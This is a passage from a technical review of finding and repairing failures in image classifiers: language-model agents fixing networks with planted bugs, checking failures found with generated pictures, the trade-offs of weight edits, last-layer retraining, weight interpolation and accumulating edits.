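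Each set of bugs had to leave the weights looking normal and have an exact repair, and undoing any one bug had to recover less than 20% of the lost performance. A second agent then had 25 minutes and 50 test runs to improve the network. It was told the network's score and the higher score of "another network" with the same design, but not that anyone had altered the weights.

The table shows the average share of the lost performance that some of the 19 language models recovered.

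| Language model | All 42 networks | Image classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 80.0% | 96.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 49.0% | 59.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 33.1% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 27.7% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.0% | 6.5% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 3.9% | 3.5% |

Opus 5.5 recovered only 6.5% on these classifiers, although it had repaired 41 of 42 in the first round of Li and colleagues' study. The difference probably comes from how the bugs interact. Undoing a single conversion fault raises the score at once, which confirms the diagnosis. With interacting bugs, the first correct edit barely changes the score, and agents often took this as a sign that they were wrong. Of the correct edits they later undid, 85% had not raised the score.

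Most of the language models touched or named an altered part of the network in at least two thirds of their attempts. This is a generous measure of finding a bug, because about half of the layers they could have picked contained altered weights. GPT-6.2 Astra did better partly because it kept more of the edits that hadn't yet raised the score. It also more often compared the network before and after an edit on the same inputs, which makes small gains easier to see.

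The low scores in the table partly reflect how quickly the agents work within the time limit. On nine of the problems, Gemini 4 Neon recovered 25% in 25 minutes and 83% in two hours, while Opus 5.5 recovered 27% and 58% in the same times.

### Planted faults and learned failures

In the studies of deployment faults and planted bugs, the researchers altered the weights of a working network, so the repair is to undo the alteration. If they flipped a layer's weights, for instance, flipping them again restores the originals. An exact repair therefore exists, and the agent can recognise it because the score returns to its old level.

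A classifier that has learned to mistake flies on flowers for bees has no alteration to undo, because gradient descent produced its weights from the training photographs and no earlier version of the network got these pictures right. Many changes to the weights would correct the prediction for a given picture of a fly, but they would have different effects on bees on flowers, flies on leaves and everything else. Choosing the best change requires information beyond the weights, either from pictures or from a person who decides which predictions should change.

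Learned failures would also lack the clues that the agent used to find deployment faults. The stored averages would match the measured ones, and the constants would still add up to about zero, because all these numbers come from the same training. One of the sound models in Li and colleagues' tests was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the same type of network that Wiles and colleagues found to mistake flies on flowers for bees. The agent correctly found no deployment fault in this model, but the model very probably had similar learned failures. An agent that can recover 96.5% of the performance lost to planted bugs may therefore do much less well on learned failures.

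Ropinski and Kranz's fixes are the best available evidence on such failures, because nobody had planted the mistakes in their classifiers. On networks with standard training, Opus corrected between 45% and 62% of the targeted confusions and between 78% and 88% of the misclassified sketches, but every fix reduced accuracy somewhat. Opus also had eight labelled examples of each failure, so it didn't have to discover the failures itself.

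Nearly all of these edits changed the head, which can only use features that the backbone already computes. If the backbone gives flies and bees on flowers almost the same features, no change to the head can separate them. If the features differ but the head gives them the wrong weight, an edit can work well, as it seems to have done for many of the sketches. ERT improved the features by further training on labelled pictures. With the improved features, Opus corrected 77% of confusions between broad classes of ImageNet photographs, up from 45%.

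## Is a generated failure a real failure?

People who train a classifier on generated failures have to assume that it would make the same mistakes on real pictures. They don't need this assumption when they edit a classifier to fix a mistake on a user's photograph, since that mistake is known to have happened. The assumption can be wrong if the generated picture doesn't show the class in its label, if it shows something that hardly ever occurs, or if the classifier is reacting to traces that the generator leaves in its pictures.

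### Pictures that don't show their label

To check how often Imagen draws the wrong thing, Wiles and colleagues used it to generate ten pictures for each of 200 ImageNet classes. Of the 2,000 pictures, 3.95% didn't show the class in the prompt. Many of these showed something similar, and only 1.45% of the 2,000 showed an object from the wrong WordNet family, such as a maraca instead of an ocarina, a wind instrument. The porcupine was the only class that Imagen consistently got wrong.

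These error rates are low, but so are the failure rates that the search measures, which were below 1% for plain cats, flies and crayfish. To see how much the wrong pictures matter, let e be their share of all pictures, r the classifier's true failure rate on correct pictures, and q the chance that a wrong picture counts as a failure. Then

observed rate = (1 − e) r + e q.

If Imagen draws a maraca instead of an ocarina and the classifier recognises the maraca, the program still records a failure, because the image is labelled "ocarina". So q can be close to 1. Wiles and colleagues lower q somewhat by counting only gross errors, which excludes many near misses.

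Suppose that 3% of the pictures of flies on flowers showed no fly and that all of these counted as failures. They would account for 3 points of the observed 4.11% failure rate, so nearly three quarters of the collected failures would be the generator's mistakes. The failure rate on pictures that did show a fly would be (4.11 − 3) / 0.97, or about 1.1%.

The real value of e for this prompt is unknown. For plain flies, e × q can't exceed the observed 0.48%, but longer prompts contain more details that the generator can get wrong. For example, one of the pictures Imagen generated from a prompt for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon had the lemon but no visible saltshaker.

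Generated images that don't show the intended class are overrepresented among a classifier's apparent failures, even when they are rare overall. *DILLEMA* (2025) alters existing images with a language model and a diffusion model. People found that 299 of 300 randomly chosen results still showed the original class, but they accepted only 82.7% of 100 results that a ResNet-18 had misclassified.

### When the search itself selects wrong pictures

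A guided search makes this problem worse, because it keeps changing a picture until the classifier's answer changes. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, had 220 people judge pictures from five test-generation programs. Each program started from the digit 5 or a pizza and stopped when the classifier gave a different answer. The judges decided whether each picture belonged to the task, for instance whether it was a recognisable digit, and which class it showed.

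On average, 96% of the handwritten digits and 81% of the house numbers were recognisable, but only 38% of the recognisable house numbers still showed a 5. The worst results came from DeepJanus, which redraws digits as line drawings, and Sinvad, which makes random changes to a picture's latent code. 90% of Sinvad's house numbers were recognisable, but only 9% of those were still fives, so the classifier may well have been right about most of the others. The pizza pictures did better, with at least 83% of the recognisable ones still showing a pizza, although there were only 20 pictures per program.

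Software can't yet replace human judges. Riccio and Tonella tested two automatic checkers, which reject a picture if an autoencoder trained on the classifier's training pictures reconstructs it poorly. Their verdicts matched people's 78% of the time. On ImageNet they accepted every picture, including patchworks that people couldn't recognise, and they rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's house numbers, although people could read 61% of them. Neither checker tests whether the picture still shows the right class. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) combine several measures of image similarity with a person's labels for selected pictures. This raised average accuracy by at least 12.9% over earlier methods.

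Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, compared three types of generator using the same search. The types were variational autoencoders, diffusion models and GANs, which learn to draw by trying to fool a second network that separates their pictures from real ones. The search makes random changes to the latent code and keeps those that most reduce

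score of the original class − highest score of any other class,

until the result is negative. The table covers the runs with larger changes. The first figure in each cell is the share of the classifier's supposed mistakes that two people both accepted as belonging to the task. The second is the share that also still showed the original class.

| Task | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
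| Handwritten digits | 74%, 36% | 70%, 44% | 40%, 14% |
| House numbers | 39%, 12% | 36%, 18% | 23%, 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31%, 10% | 32%, 7% | 62%, 43% |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 100%, 64% | 84%, 27% | 94%, 53% |
| ImageNet, pizza | 80%, 60% | 87%, 44% | 100%, 86% |

The diffusion model did best on CIFAR-10 and pizzas. The autoencoder did slightly better on teddy bears, but only 14 of its 100 starting pictures were usable. Across all five tasks, people confirmed 162 of the diffusion model's 429 supposed failures, or 38%. These percentages are somewhat low because a picture counts as unconfirmed if the two people disagreed about it.

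This search rewards a picture whose object has changed class as much as one the classifier gets wrong, as with the 9 that turned into a 4. Maryam and colleagues also set guidance to 3.5 for the starting picture but only 1.4 during the search, which ties the picture less closely to the prompt. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5. Newer models would presumably follow the prompt better, though SDXL, which is newer, still left the object out of about 16% of Sivakumar and colleagues' filtered pictures.

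### Things that hardly ever occur

A generated image can show the right class and still be unrepresentative. Wiles and colleagues looked through 100 images of crayfish generated by Imagen and found that 9% showed blue ones. They give an estimate that only about one crayfish in 10,000 turns blue.

Suppose the network misclassified one in ten blue crayfish and got all other crayfish right. Its failure rate on Imagen's pictures would be 0.9%, close to the 0.93% that Wiles and colleagues measured, but its failure rate on wild crayfish would be 0.001%. The failure would be real, but hardly anyone would encounter it. Whether it is worth repairing depends on how often the condition occurs in use and how much harm a mistake does, and generated pictures can't be used to estimate either.

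A generator's biases can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion to generate images of "a photo of a plate in the grass", and a classifier trained on ImageNet recognised only 2% of the plates. Plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, but Stable Diffusion almost always generates empty ones, even when the prompt doesn't mention grass, so the missing food may explain errors that would otherwise be blamed on the grass.

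To separate the two causes, Vendrow and colleagues used textual inversion. This technique leaves the generator's weights unchanged and learns the numbers that represent a new "word" from example pictures, in this case ImageNet's plates. A prompt containing that word produces plates that look like ImageNet's, usually with food. The classifier recognised 90% of these plates with no other change to the prompt, 75% when they were in the grass and 6% when they were empty. The researchers' photographs of a real plate, with and without food, confirmed that emptiness was the main problem.

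The classifier did have a serious failure mode, but "in the grass" was the wrong description of it. Someone who trusted the first result and added photographs of picnic plates full of food to the training set would have repaired very little.

### Traces of the generator

Neural networks can tell generated pictures from photographs, even though people often can't. Most of the networks in *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024) learned to separate the two with over 98% accuracy. According to *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), this is still very easy with current generators such as FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a classifier identified with 100% accuracy which of four generators had made a picture, even when the picture was blurry.

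These networks had learned to look for traces, but an ordinary classifier might ignore them. One way to test this is to pass photographs through the generator without changing what they show, as *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) did with photographs from 15 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50 classified 79.86% of both the originals and the reconstructions correctly, and the accuracy of three other networks changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. In *PRISM* (2025), a classifier's scores on medical images also hardly changed after reconstruction.

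Prabhu and colleagues then had a language model change one thing in each photograph's caption, such as the background or the breed of the dogs pulling a sled, and had Stable Diffusion edit the photograph to match. The ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 5.8 points, to 74.01%. The reconstructions indicate that traces didn't cause this drop, but wrong pictures may have caused some of it. Fifteen people judged a sample of 50 edited pictures and found the original label still plausible for 95%. In the worst case, the other 5% are wrong pictures and all of them were counted as failures (e = 5%, q = 1). The observed failure rate of 26% would then mean a true rate of about 22%, compared with 20% on the original photographs, so only about two of the 5.8 points would be real.

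A reconstruction stays close to its photograph, so this control is weaker evidence about images generated from a prompt alone. For those images, the plain prompt serves as a similar control. Imagen presumably leaves its traces in the flies it generates from the plain prompt too, and the network failed on fewer than 1% of those.

### Generated changes compared with real ones

The best evidence that generated failures match real ones comes from medical imaging, where hospitals already have images from different scanners and patients. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from one make of scanner, or from patients of one sex. They then measured how much performance changed on real X-rays from the other group, and checked whether generated X-rays would have predicted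 the change.

Stammel and colleagues' generator is a variational autoencoder that also receives the scanner type and the patient's sex. It infers a latent code from an X-ray and decodes the same code with a different scanner or sex. This is meant to keep the patient's anatomy and change only what depends on the scanner or sex. For comparison, they also tried simple distortions, such as blurring the X-rays or raising the contrast. They ran a similar test on mammograms with classifiers that grade breast density, using one scanner for training and three others for testing.

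In the table, "direction" is how often the generated images correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall. The correlation r is 1 if the predicted and real changes lie on a rising straight line. Kendall's τ compares rankings. It takes every pair of results and calculates

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

| Change | Direction | r, generated | τ, generated | r, best distortion | τ, best distortion |
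|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, scanner | 100% | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| X-ray, sex | 83% | 0.85 | 0.70 | about 0.47 | at most 0.36 |
| X-ray, both | 100% | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Mammogram, scanner | 96% | 0.69 | 0.53 | lower | lower |

The generated images clearly predicted real changes better than the distortions did, but they were less accurate about the size of the change in mammograms. For one scanner, their average error was 0.031, hardly better than the best distortion's 0.033.

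For the X-ray scanners, r is much higher than τ because the generated images predicted which scanner would lower performance, but apparently not which classifier would do best on it. The 18 classifiers form 153 pairs, and a τ of 0.49 means that 114 pairs are in the same order and 39 in the opposite order. In 81 pairs, the two classifiers were tested on different scanners. Performance fell on one scanner and rose on the other, and the generated images got the direction right every time, so these 81 pairs were probably all in the right order. That leaves 33 correct pairs out of the other 72, about what one would expect from guessing, so the generated images are apparently little help in choosing between classifiers for the same scanner.

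The generator had also trained on images from the scanners and patient groups that it later imitated, though not on the patients in the test or on any diagnoses. Stammel and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to changes represented in the generator's training data. A hospital about to buy a new type of scanner may have no images from it to train a generator on. A change of scanner or patient group also affects a whole collection of images, whereas a fly on a flower is one unusual kind of image within a class.

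*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) reports a similar comparison for networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Their accuracy on artificially degraded pictures correlated with their accuracy on photos taken in bad conditions, with coefficients between 0.78 and 0.86. Simple distortions appear to be a better stand-in for real conditions in street scenes than in medical imaging, perhaps because artificial fog resembles real fog more than extra contrast resembles the images from another scanner.

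### Checking a single failure

For one suspected failure mode, such as flies on flowers, four checks can settle most doubts.

The easiest way to check whether the failures are real is to have people label the pictures. The 2,800 pictures of flies on flowers contained about 115 failures, including the 20 that the classifier labelled as bees, and one person could look through these failures in an hour. It is better to ask people which class a picture shows than whether its label is right, and to give them enough time. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Chatzimparmpas and Nakamura, 2025) found in an experiment with 50,444 participants that display time affects how accurately people can tell that a picture is generated. However, a picture that looks artificial can still be a valid test if it clearly shows a fly.

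A control prompt leaves out the suspected cause and keeps everything else. If the generator makes equally many mistakes with both prompts, and q is also the same, then subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

difference = (1 − e) × (r with the flower − r without it).

Wrong pictures slightly shrink the difference in results between the two prompts, but they can't create one unless the longer prompt produces more of them. People should therefore label pictures from both prompts. A control prompt would probably also have exposed the error about the plates, because "a photo of a plate" produces empty plates too.

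A second generator helps to rule out traces, especially if it is of a different kind. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) tested a detector of generated pictures on several families of generator. The detector's average precision was 0.87 for diffusion models that work on a compressed image, 0.41 for those that work directly on pixels and 0.36 for GANs, so the families don't seem to share one set of traces. Imagen works on pixels and Stable Diffusion on a compressed image, which makes Stable Diffusion a fairly independent check. In Stable Diffusion's pictures, the net still caused many more failures on crayfish, but the flower made almost no difference to flies. Two generators can still share a bias, since both are trained on pictures from the web, and even the Bing search engine returned mostly empty plates.

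Real photographs are the most convincing check, because they have no generator's traces and can't show an invented crayfish. But they also need checking, since people in Vendrow and colleagues' study found the requested object and setting less often in pictures from Bing than in generated ones. Testing for a rare error also takes many photographs. If the network mistakes 0.72% of real flies on flowers for bees, 100 photographs have about an even chance of containing no such error. For the orange minivans in snow, 16 photographs were enough to test for the error.

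### What the search misses

These checks apply only to failures that the search has found. Wiles and colleagues provide a useful comparison for judging the search's coverage, which depends on how many failures it misses.

| Class | Failures on plain generated pictures | Failures on ImageNet test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | 0.11% | 16% |
| Fly | 0.48% | 8% |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | 18% |

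The same network fails 17 to 145 times as often on photographs as on generated images. Wiles and colleagues suggest that Imagen's pictures are more typical and conservative than the ones people take. Even the failure modes that the search found look mild. For example, the network failed on 4.11% of generated images of flies on flowers, about half its failure rate on ordinary photographs of flies.

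These figures imply that at least 94% of the network's failures on ImageNet's flies involve kinds of picture that Imagen generates less often than they occur in ImageNet, or never generates. The network failed on 8% of ImageNet's flies. Its failures on the kinds that Imagen generates at least as often as they occur in ImageNet make up at most 0.48% of Imagen's flies. They therefore make up at most 0.48% of ImageNet's flies, which is 6% of the failures there.

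The figures are rough because ImageNet has only 50 test photographs per class, so 8% is four photographs, and some of the labels may be debatable. But a network with a true failure rate of 0.48% would misclassify four or more of 50 fly photographs only about once in 10,000 tries, so the gap is very unlikely to be chance.

A more specific prompt can produce some of the missing pictures, but a person or a program has to come up with it. ImageNet contains a photograph of a lawnmower falling from the sky, and Wiles and colleagues say Imagen might almost never generate such a picture when prompted for a lawnmower. Composition may be part of what is missing. Geng and colleagues altered aircraft photographs enough to damage the details that define the class, but the altered photographs were still better training data than fully generated pictures. They speculate that this was because the altered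 photographs kept the overall composition of the originals.

Newer generators may not solve this. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on pictures from one generator at a time. When trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the classifier scored 79.6% on new pictures from the same generator and 45.5% on photographs. With the newer Flux-dev it scored 95.5% and 19.3%, and with Qwen 97.9% and 9.9%. The newer generators seem to draw classes that are easier to tell apart, whereas a search for a classifier's mistakes needs pictures that are hard to classify.

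A search that finds no failures therefore proves little about real pictures. Suppose a classifier gets all of 1,000 generated pictures right. If its failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^1000, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.3%. We can then be fairly confident that it fails on less than 0.3% of the pictures this prompt produces. As Wiles and colleagues point out, this guarantee would apply to real pictures only if the generator produced each kind of picture as often as it occurs in reality. For Persian cats, 1,000 plain generated pictures would contain about one failure, while the network got about one in six real photographs wrong.

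## How far a repair reaches and what else it changes

Repairing a real failure may still do more harm than good. Training on generated images can correct several failures at once, but it changes the whole network. An edit usually corrects one specified failure by changing a small part of the weights, though it can still affect how the model classifies many other images.

### The methods side by side

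The table compares SafeFix, the data repair by Xu and colleagues, with four kinds of editing: the rank-one method of Santurkar and colleagues, the learned mask of Yang and colleagues, X-Edit by Liu and colleagues, and the language-model agents that Ropinski and Kranz tested.

| | SafeFix | Rank-one edit | Learned mask | X-Edit | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the diagnosis | Programs that tag pictures and flag weak slices | User, who names a concept and its replacement | User, who labels a failing picture | User, who labels failing pictures | User, who says which predictions should change |
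| Pictures needed | 100 to 10,000 generated, plus the training set | One or a few altered photographs, plus ordinary ones to compute C | One | One, plus stored statistics from 500 others | Five or eight, plus 64 for reference |
| Faults per repair | Several | One concept | One picture | One picture at a time, up to 93 per network | One request |
| Reach across classes | The classes in the generated pictures | Classes that the exemplar doesn't show | Up to 32 classes in one style, with mixed success | Not tested | The classes in the request |
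| Change in overall accuracy | Gain of 0.5 to 2.7 points | Loss of at most 0.25 points, by design | From no loss to a loss of 33 points, after 3 to 93 corrections | From a gain of 0.2 to a loss of 5.7 points, after 3 to 93 corrections | Average loss of 3 to 4 points |
| Compute | 70 minutes per 1,000 faces, then retraining | Optimises one layer; no time given | Nine hours once, then up to 100 gradient steps per edit | 0.2 to 1.3 seconds per picture | About three minutes per request |
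| Access needed | Training set, and permission to retrain | Weights | Weights | Weights | Weights |

The accuracy figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Xu and colleagues measured SafeFix on the same photographs they had used to choose the slices. The learned mask's accuracy losses come from Liu and colleagues' test, which the mask wasn't designed for.

The agents' accuracy loss also depends on which language model they use. The figure in the table is for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. With three open-weight models, accuracy fell by 5 to 6 points for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 4 to 12 for GLM-5.3-Flash and 10 to 18 for Gemma-4-26B.

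SafeFix has a clear advantage in how many faults it can address at once. With 1,000 new faces, the ResNet-18's overall accuracy was 91.69% when the pictures combined red hair, brown skin and a sad expression, and between 91.31% and 91.68% when they showed only one of the three, so covering more faults didn't lower accuracy.

### When a repair pays

Whether a repair is worthwhile depends on how common the slice is. Let p be the slice's share of all pictures, e the error rate on it and r the share of those errors that the repair fixes. If the repair also costs c in accuracy elsewhere, the overall change is

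p × e × r − c.

Suppose the classifier gets 40% of the slice wrong and the repair fixes 80% of these errors. Overall accuracy then rises by 0.32p, where p is the slice's share of the data. The red-haired people in the lipstick example make up 3% of the data, so the gain is 0.96 points, or about 10 pictures in 1,000. If an edit fixes those 10 but lowers accuracy on the other pictures by 3 points, it adds about 30 errors.

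Such an edit can still be right if each error on the slice counts at least about 3.1 times as much as an ordinary error (3 / 0.96). If all errors counted equally, the edit would be right only if the slice made up more than 9.4% of all pictures (3 / 0.32), but Xu and colleagues count a slice as rare only below 5%.

The result changes quickly with the cost:

| Cost elsewhere, in points | Slice share needed, with equal weights | Weight needed for a 3% slice |
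|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.16% | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.8% | 0.26 |
| 1 | 3.1% | 1.04 |
| 3 | 9.4% | 3.1 |
| 6 | 18.8% | 6.3 |

Fixing this slice would easily outweigh a 0.25-point loss in overall accuracy, the limit that Santurkar and colleagues set for an edit. The loss can be even smaller when an edit can exactly reverse the fault. On the deployment faults that Li and colleagues planted, none of the agent's edits lowered a model's score by more than 0.03 points.

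Accuracy on a full test set already includes the corrected errors, so adding them again would count the gain twice. When Opus fixed errors on sketches in a vision transformer that was 90% accurate, 7% of the correct predictions elsewhere became wrong, a loss of about 6.3 points. Overall accuracy fell by only 4.1 points, so the edit also gained about 2.2 points. To break even, a user would have to value each corrected error nearly three times as much as each new one. The ratio for a ResNet-18 is also about three.

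Repairing a traffic sign classifier with Defuse raised accuracy in the failure regions by 57.8 points and lowered it on the ordinary test set by one point. The ordinary set already contains some signs like those in the failure regions, so the repair improves overall accuracy on the road only if such signs are more common there than in the test set by more than about 1.7 percentage points (1 / 57.8).

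For very rare failures, almost any side effect outweighs the benefit of the repair. Suppose flies on flowers make up one picture in 10,000 and the network fails on 4.11% of them, as it did on the generated ones. Fixing 80% of these failures would correct about one picture in 300,000. An edit that broke one of ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs would introduce errors at six times that rate. The repair makes sense only where such flies are common, as in an app for gardeners, or where the mistake is unusually harmful. For example, a missed collapsed lung in a patient without a chest drain could reasonably count far more than an ordinary error.

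Applying the edit only to pictures that resemble the slice can also reduce the damage to other pictures. Kim and Do take this approach, adding their correction only to features close to a class average. Suppose a filter recognises 90% of the slice and lets through 10% of the other pictures. The gain falls from 0.96 to 0.86 points, and if the damage is spread evenly, the loss falls from 3 points to 0.3. In practice the loss would probably fall less, because the pictures most likely to pass the filter are also the ones the edit is most likely to harm.

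### Retraining only the last layer

Some methods change more than a typical edit but less than full retraining. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed one called deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why it works.

Engineers first train the network as usual, then freeze the backbone and train a new head on separate pictures in which every group is equally common. A group is a class combined with a possibly misleading cue, so blond men are one group. If 95 of 100 blond people in the training set are women, a head that treats a woman's face as evidence of blond hair does better on 95 pictures and worse on five. If women make up half of the blond people and half of the people with other hair colours, this cue no longer helps, so training makes the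 head rely more on the hair.

Like the agents' edits to the head, this works only if the backbone already computes useful features of the hair.

Hill and colleagues varied how balanced the groups were in the pictures used for the original training and in those used for the new head. The minority groups ranged from 5% of the size of the majority groups to equal size. The new head clearly improved results for the worst-off group only when its pictures were better balanced than the original ones. The ordinary network also trained on the pictures set aside for the new head, so the comparison was fair in the amount of data.

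They also found that a head trained on pictures with a given balance did about as well on the worst-off group as a whole network trained on the same balance. On a test with birds over land and water, the correlation between the two was above 0.9. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from the balanced pictures. Retraining the head takes little computation, but someone still has to find enough pictures of the rare group.

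A variant called automatic feature reweighting doesn't need to know the groups. It gives each picture a weight proportional to

β exp(−γ q),

where q is the original network's probability for the correct class, β is one divided by the number of pictures in that class, and γ is a setting. If γ is 4, a picture with q = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one of the same class with q = 0.9. Rare groups tend to get more weight because the network does badly on them. Mislabelled pictures would presumably get more weight too.

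Generated images could add examples to the rare groups. Chegini and Feizi's repair trained only the classifier's head on generated images, but it seems to have caused nearly as many errors as it fixed. Changing only a few layers doesn't by itself limit a repair's effects to the errors it targets.

### Going only part of the way

A user can also weaken a repair after making it. If θ_old is the list of weights before the repair and θ_new the list after it, one can use a mixture:

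θ(α) = (1 − α) θ_old + α θ_new.

Wortsman et al. and Ilharco et al. both used this kind of interpolation in 2022. It requires no further training, only both sets of weights.

An example in which only the head changes shows why a mixture can do better than either network. Suppose that on a picture of a fly, "bee" leads "fly" by 2 before the repair and trails it by 3 after. The scores are linear in the head's weights, so in the mixture "bee" leads by 2 − 5α, and the mixture gets the fly right when α exceeds 0.4. On a picture of a bee, "bee" leads by 4 before the repair and trails by 1 after. Its lead in the mixture is 4 − 5α, so the mixture gets the bee right when α is below 0.8. Any α between 0.4 and 0.8 therefore gets both pictures right, while the old and new networks each get one wrong.

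If the repair also changes the backbone, the scores no longer follow a straight line, and α has to be found by testing. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports such a test on a large model fine-tuned to recognise 200 bird species. The fine-tuned model scored 91.1 on these birds and 71.6 on a separate bird collection. At α = 0.5, it scored 91.5 and 82.3. For a model fine-tuned in a different way, the scores went from 91.2 and 76.0 to 91.5 and 82.0. Both models regained part of the ability they had lost without scoring lower on the new task.

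Whether interpolating with the original model's weights helps depends on how good that model was. In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025), interpolation helped every standard method on the DomainNet collection, where the original model already did well. On the wildlife photographs of iWildCam, where the original model did badly, the same methods worked better without interpolation. The original model does badly by definition on the slice being repaired, so mixing its weights back in will tend to weaken the repair, though it may protect other pictures.

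Protecting old abilities during training may work better than restoring them afterwards. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares interpolation with DiVE, a fine-tuning method designed to preserve those abilities. Both scored 82.5 on ImageNet, the target task, but on tasks outside the training, DiVE averaged 63.7 and the interpolated model 57.3. Interpolating DiVE's own weights raised its average to 64.6. The researchers chose the interpolation coefficient α for ImageNet accuracy alone, so a different value might have protected the other tasks better.

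These three tests fine-tuned models for a whole task rather than repairing one failure mode, but the formula applies to edits too. In a linear layer, halving a rank-one edit halves every shift it causes in the layer's output. Since agents almost always edit the head, a user could check whether an edit is larger than it needs to be by lowering α until the edit only just fixes the support pictures.

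### When edits accumulate

A classifier that stays in use will probably need more than one repair. With retraining, the next training set can include the pictures from every earlier repair. Each weight edit is made on top of the earlier ones, so it can undo them or add to their side effects.

After n edits to one linear layer, the value for an unrelated key k has moved by

Δ₁k + Δ₂k + … + Δₙk.

If the shifts are similar in size but point in unrelated directions, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of edits, so 100 edits move the value about ten times as far as one. If they all point the same way, 100 edits move it 100 times as far. A prediction changes only when the shift is large enough to put another class ahead, so the damage could stay hidden for many edits and then appear quickly.

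There is little direct evidence on how successive edits affect an image classifier. Yang and colleagues started every edit from the original network, and Ropinski and Kranz left sequences of edits to future work. Liu and colleagues provide the closest evidence, because they corrected many errors in the same network. X-Edit, which has a term to protect earlier edits, lost only one point of test accuracy when it corrected 92 errors on skin photographs.

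The learned mask gives some indication of what happens without such protection. On blood cells, retinas and skin, it lost between 0.23 and 0.31 points for each error it had to correct, so the loss was roughly proportional to the number of errors. But these are final totals from different tasks, and the organ and liver tasks don't fit the pattern. Liu and colleagues don't report how accuracy changed as the edits accumulated.

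Letting X-Edit change more layers or take more optimisation steps fixed more errors but lowered test accuracy further. Protecting more stored pictures reduced the drop in accuracy, but this protection has a limit. In a ViT-B/16, the key that enters a feed-forward network has 768 numbers. The keys of 500 stored pictures can occupy up to 500 independent directions, which leaves at least 268 free. Each new repair that has to be protected can use up another direction, and once none are left, any further edit must disturb something already protected.

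*ReasonEdit* (2026) tested longer sequences of edits on vision-language models. It drew edits from a collection of more than 5,000 and, after every 200, tested a random 50 of those made so far. Methods that change the weights, including fine-tuning and MEND, became less accurate and generalised less as the edits accumulated, while methods that store the edits separately and look them up declined less.

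In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, accuracy dropped sharply after 50 edits. After 250, two methods that train the last language layer scored close to zero on both versions of Qwen3-VL. On the smaller version, the methods that fine-tune the weights scored much higher on the last quarter of the edits than on the first, which indicates that later edits had erased earlier ones. Another method, WISE, scored equally badly on the first and last quarters, so its edits probably interfered with one another instead.

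As the number of edits rises, which property suffers depends on the method. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) compared 1, 50, 100 and 200 edits to a medical model, and results generally got worse with more edits. LoRA lost locality in particular. A method called BE preserved more locality but became less reliable and generalised less.

Results from text-only language models are only suggestive for image classifiers, because the edits change facts rather than object recognition. *MEMOIR* (2025) made 7,000 edits to one such language model.

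| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| WISE | 0.59 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| GRACE | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| MEMOIR | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

X-Edit protects stored keys in a way that Liu and colleagues took from AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit's collapse shows that this protection can fail over a long sequence of edits, although 7,000 edits are far more than the 93 in Liu and colleagues' largest test. MEMOIR still had a reliability of 0.87 and a locality of 0.98 after 15,000 edits, so a collapse isn't inevitable.

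Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, attribute the damage in language models to edits that fit the new facts too closely and edited weights that grow out of proportion to the rest. They stopped the optimisation early and limited this growth, which let them make 10,000 edits without lowering the model's performance on other tasks. Both remedies would be easy to try on an image classifier. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) also found that two newer editing methods kept a model's internal responses to 1,000 unrelated prompts close to the originals.

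### Making and testing edits with generated pictures

A user can combine generating pictures with editing weights. Guided search already produces the pair of pictures that a rank-one edit needs, one that the classifier gets right and an altered version that it gets wrong.

The altered picture must still show the original class. If the search has turned a fly into a bee, the edit will teach the network to process bees as flies. One such mistake would do little harm in a large training set, but when the edit uses a single pair, the mistake determines the whole repair. A person should therefore check every pair, which is easy when there are only a few.

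Generated pictures can also help train an editing method. Yang and colleagues trained the hypernetwork for their learned mask on photographs with pasted patches, which worked about as well as adversarial perturbations and take less computation to make. They leave open which artificial pictures would be best. Generated failures might be a better choice, since they resemble the mistakes the method later has to correct.

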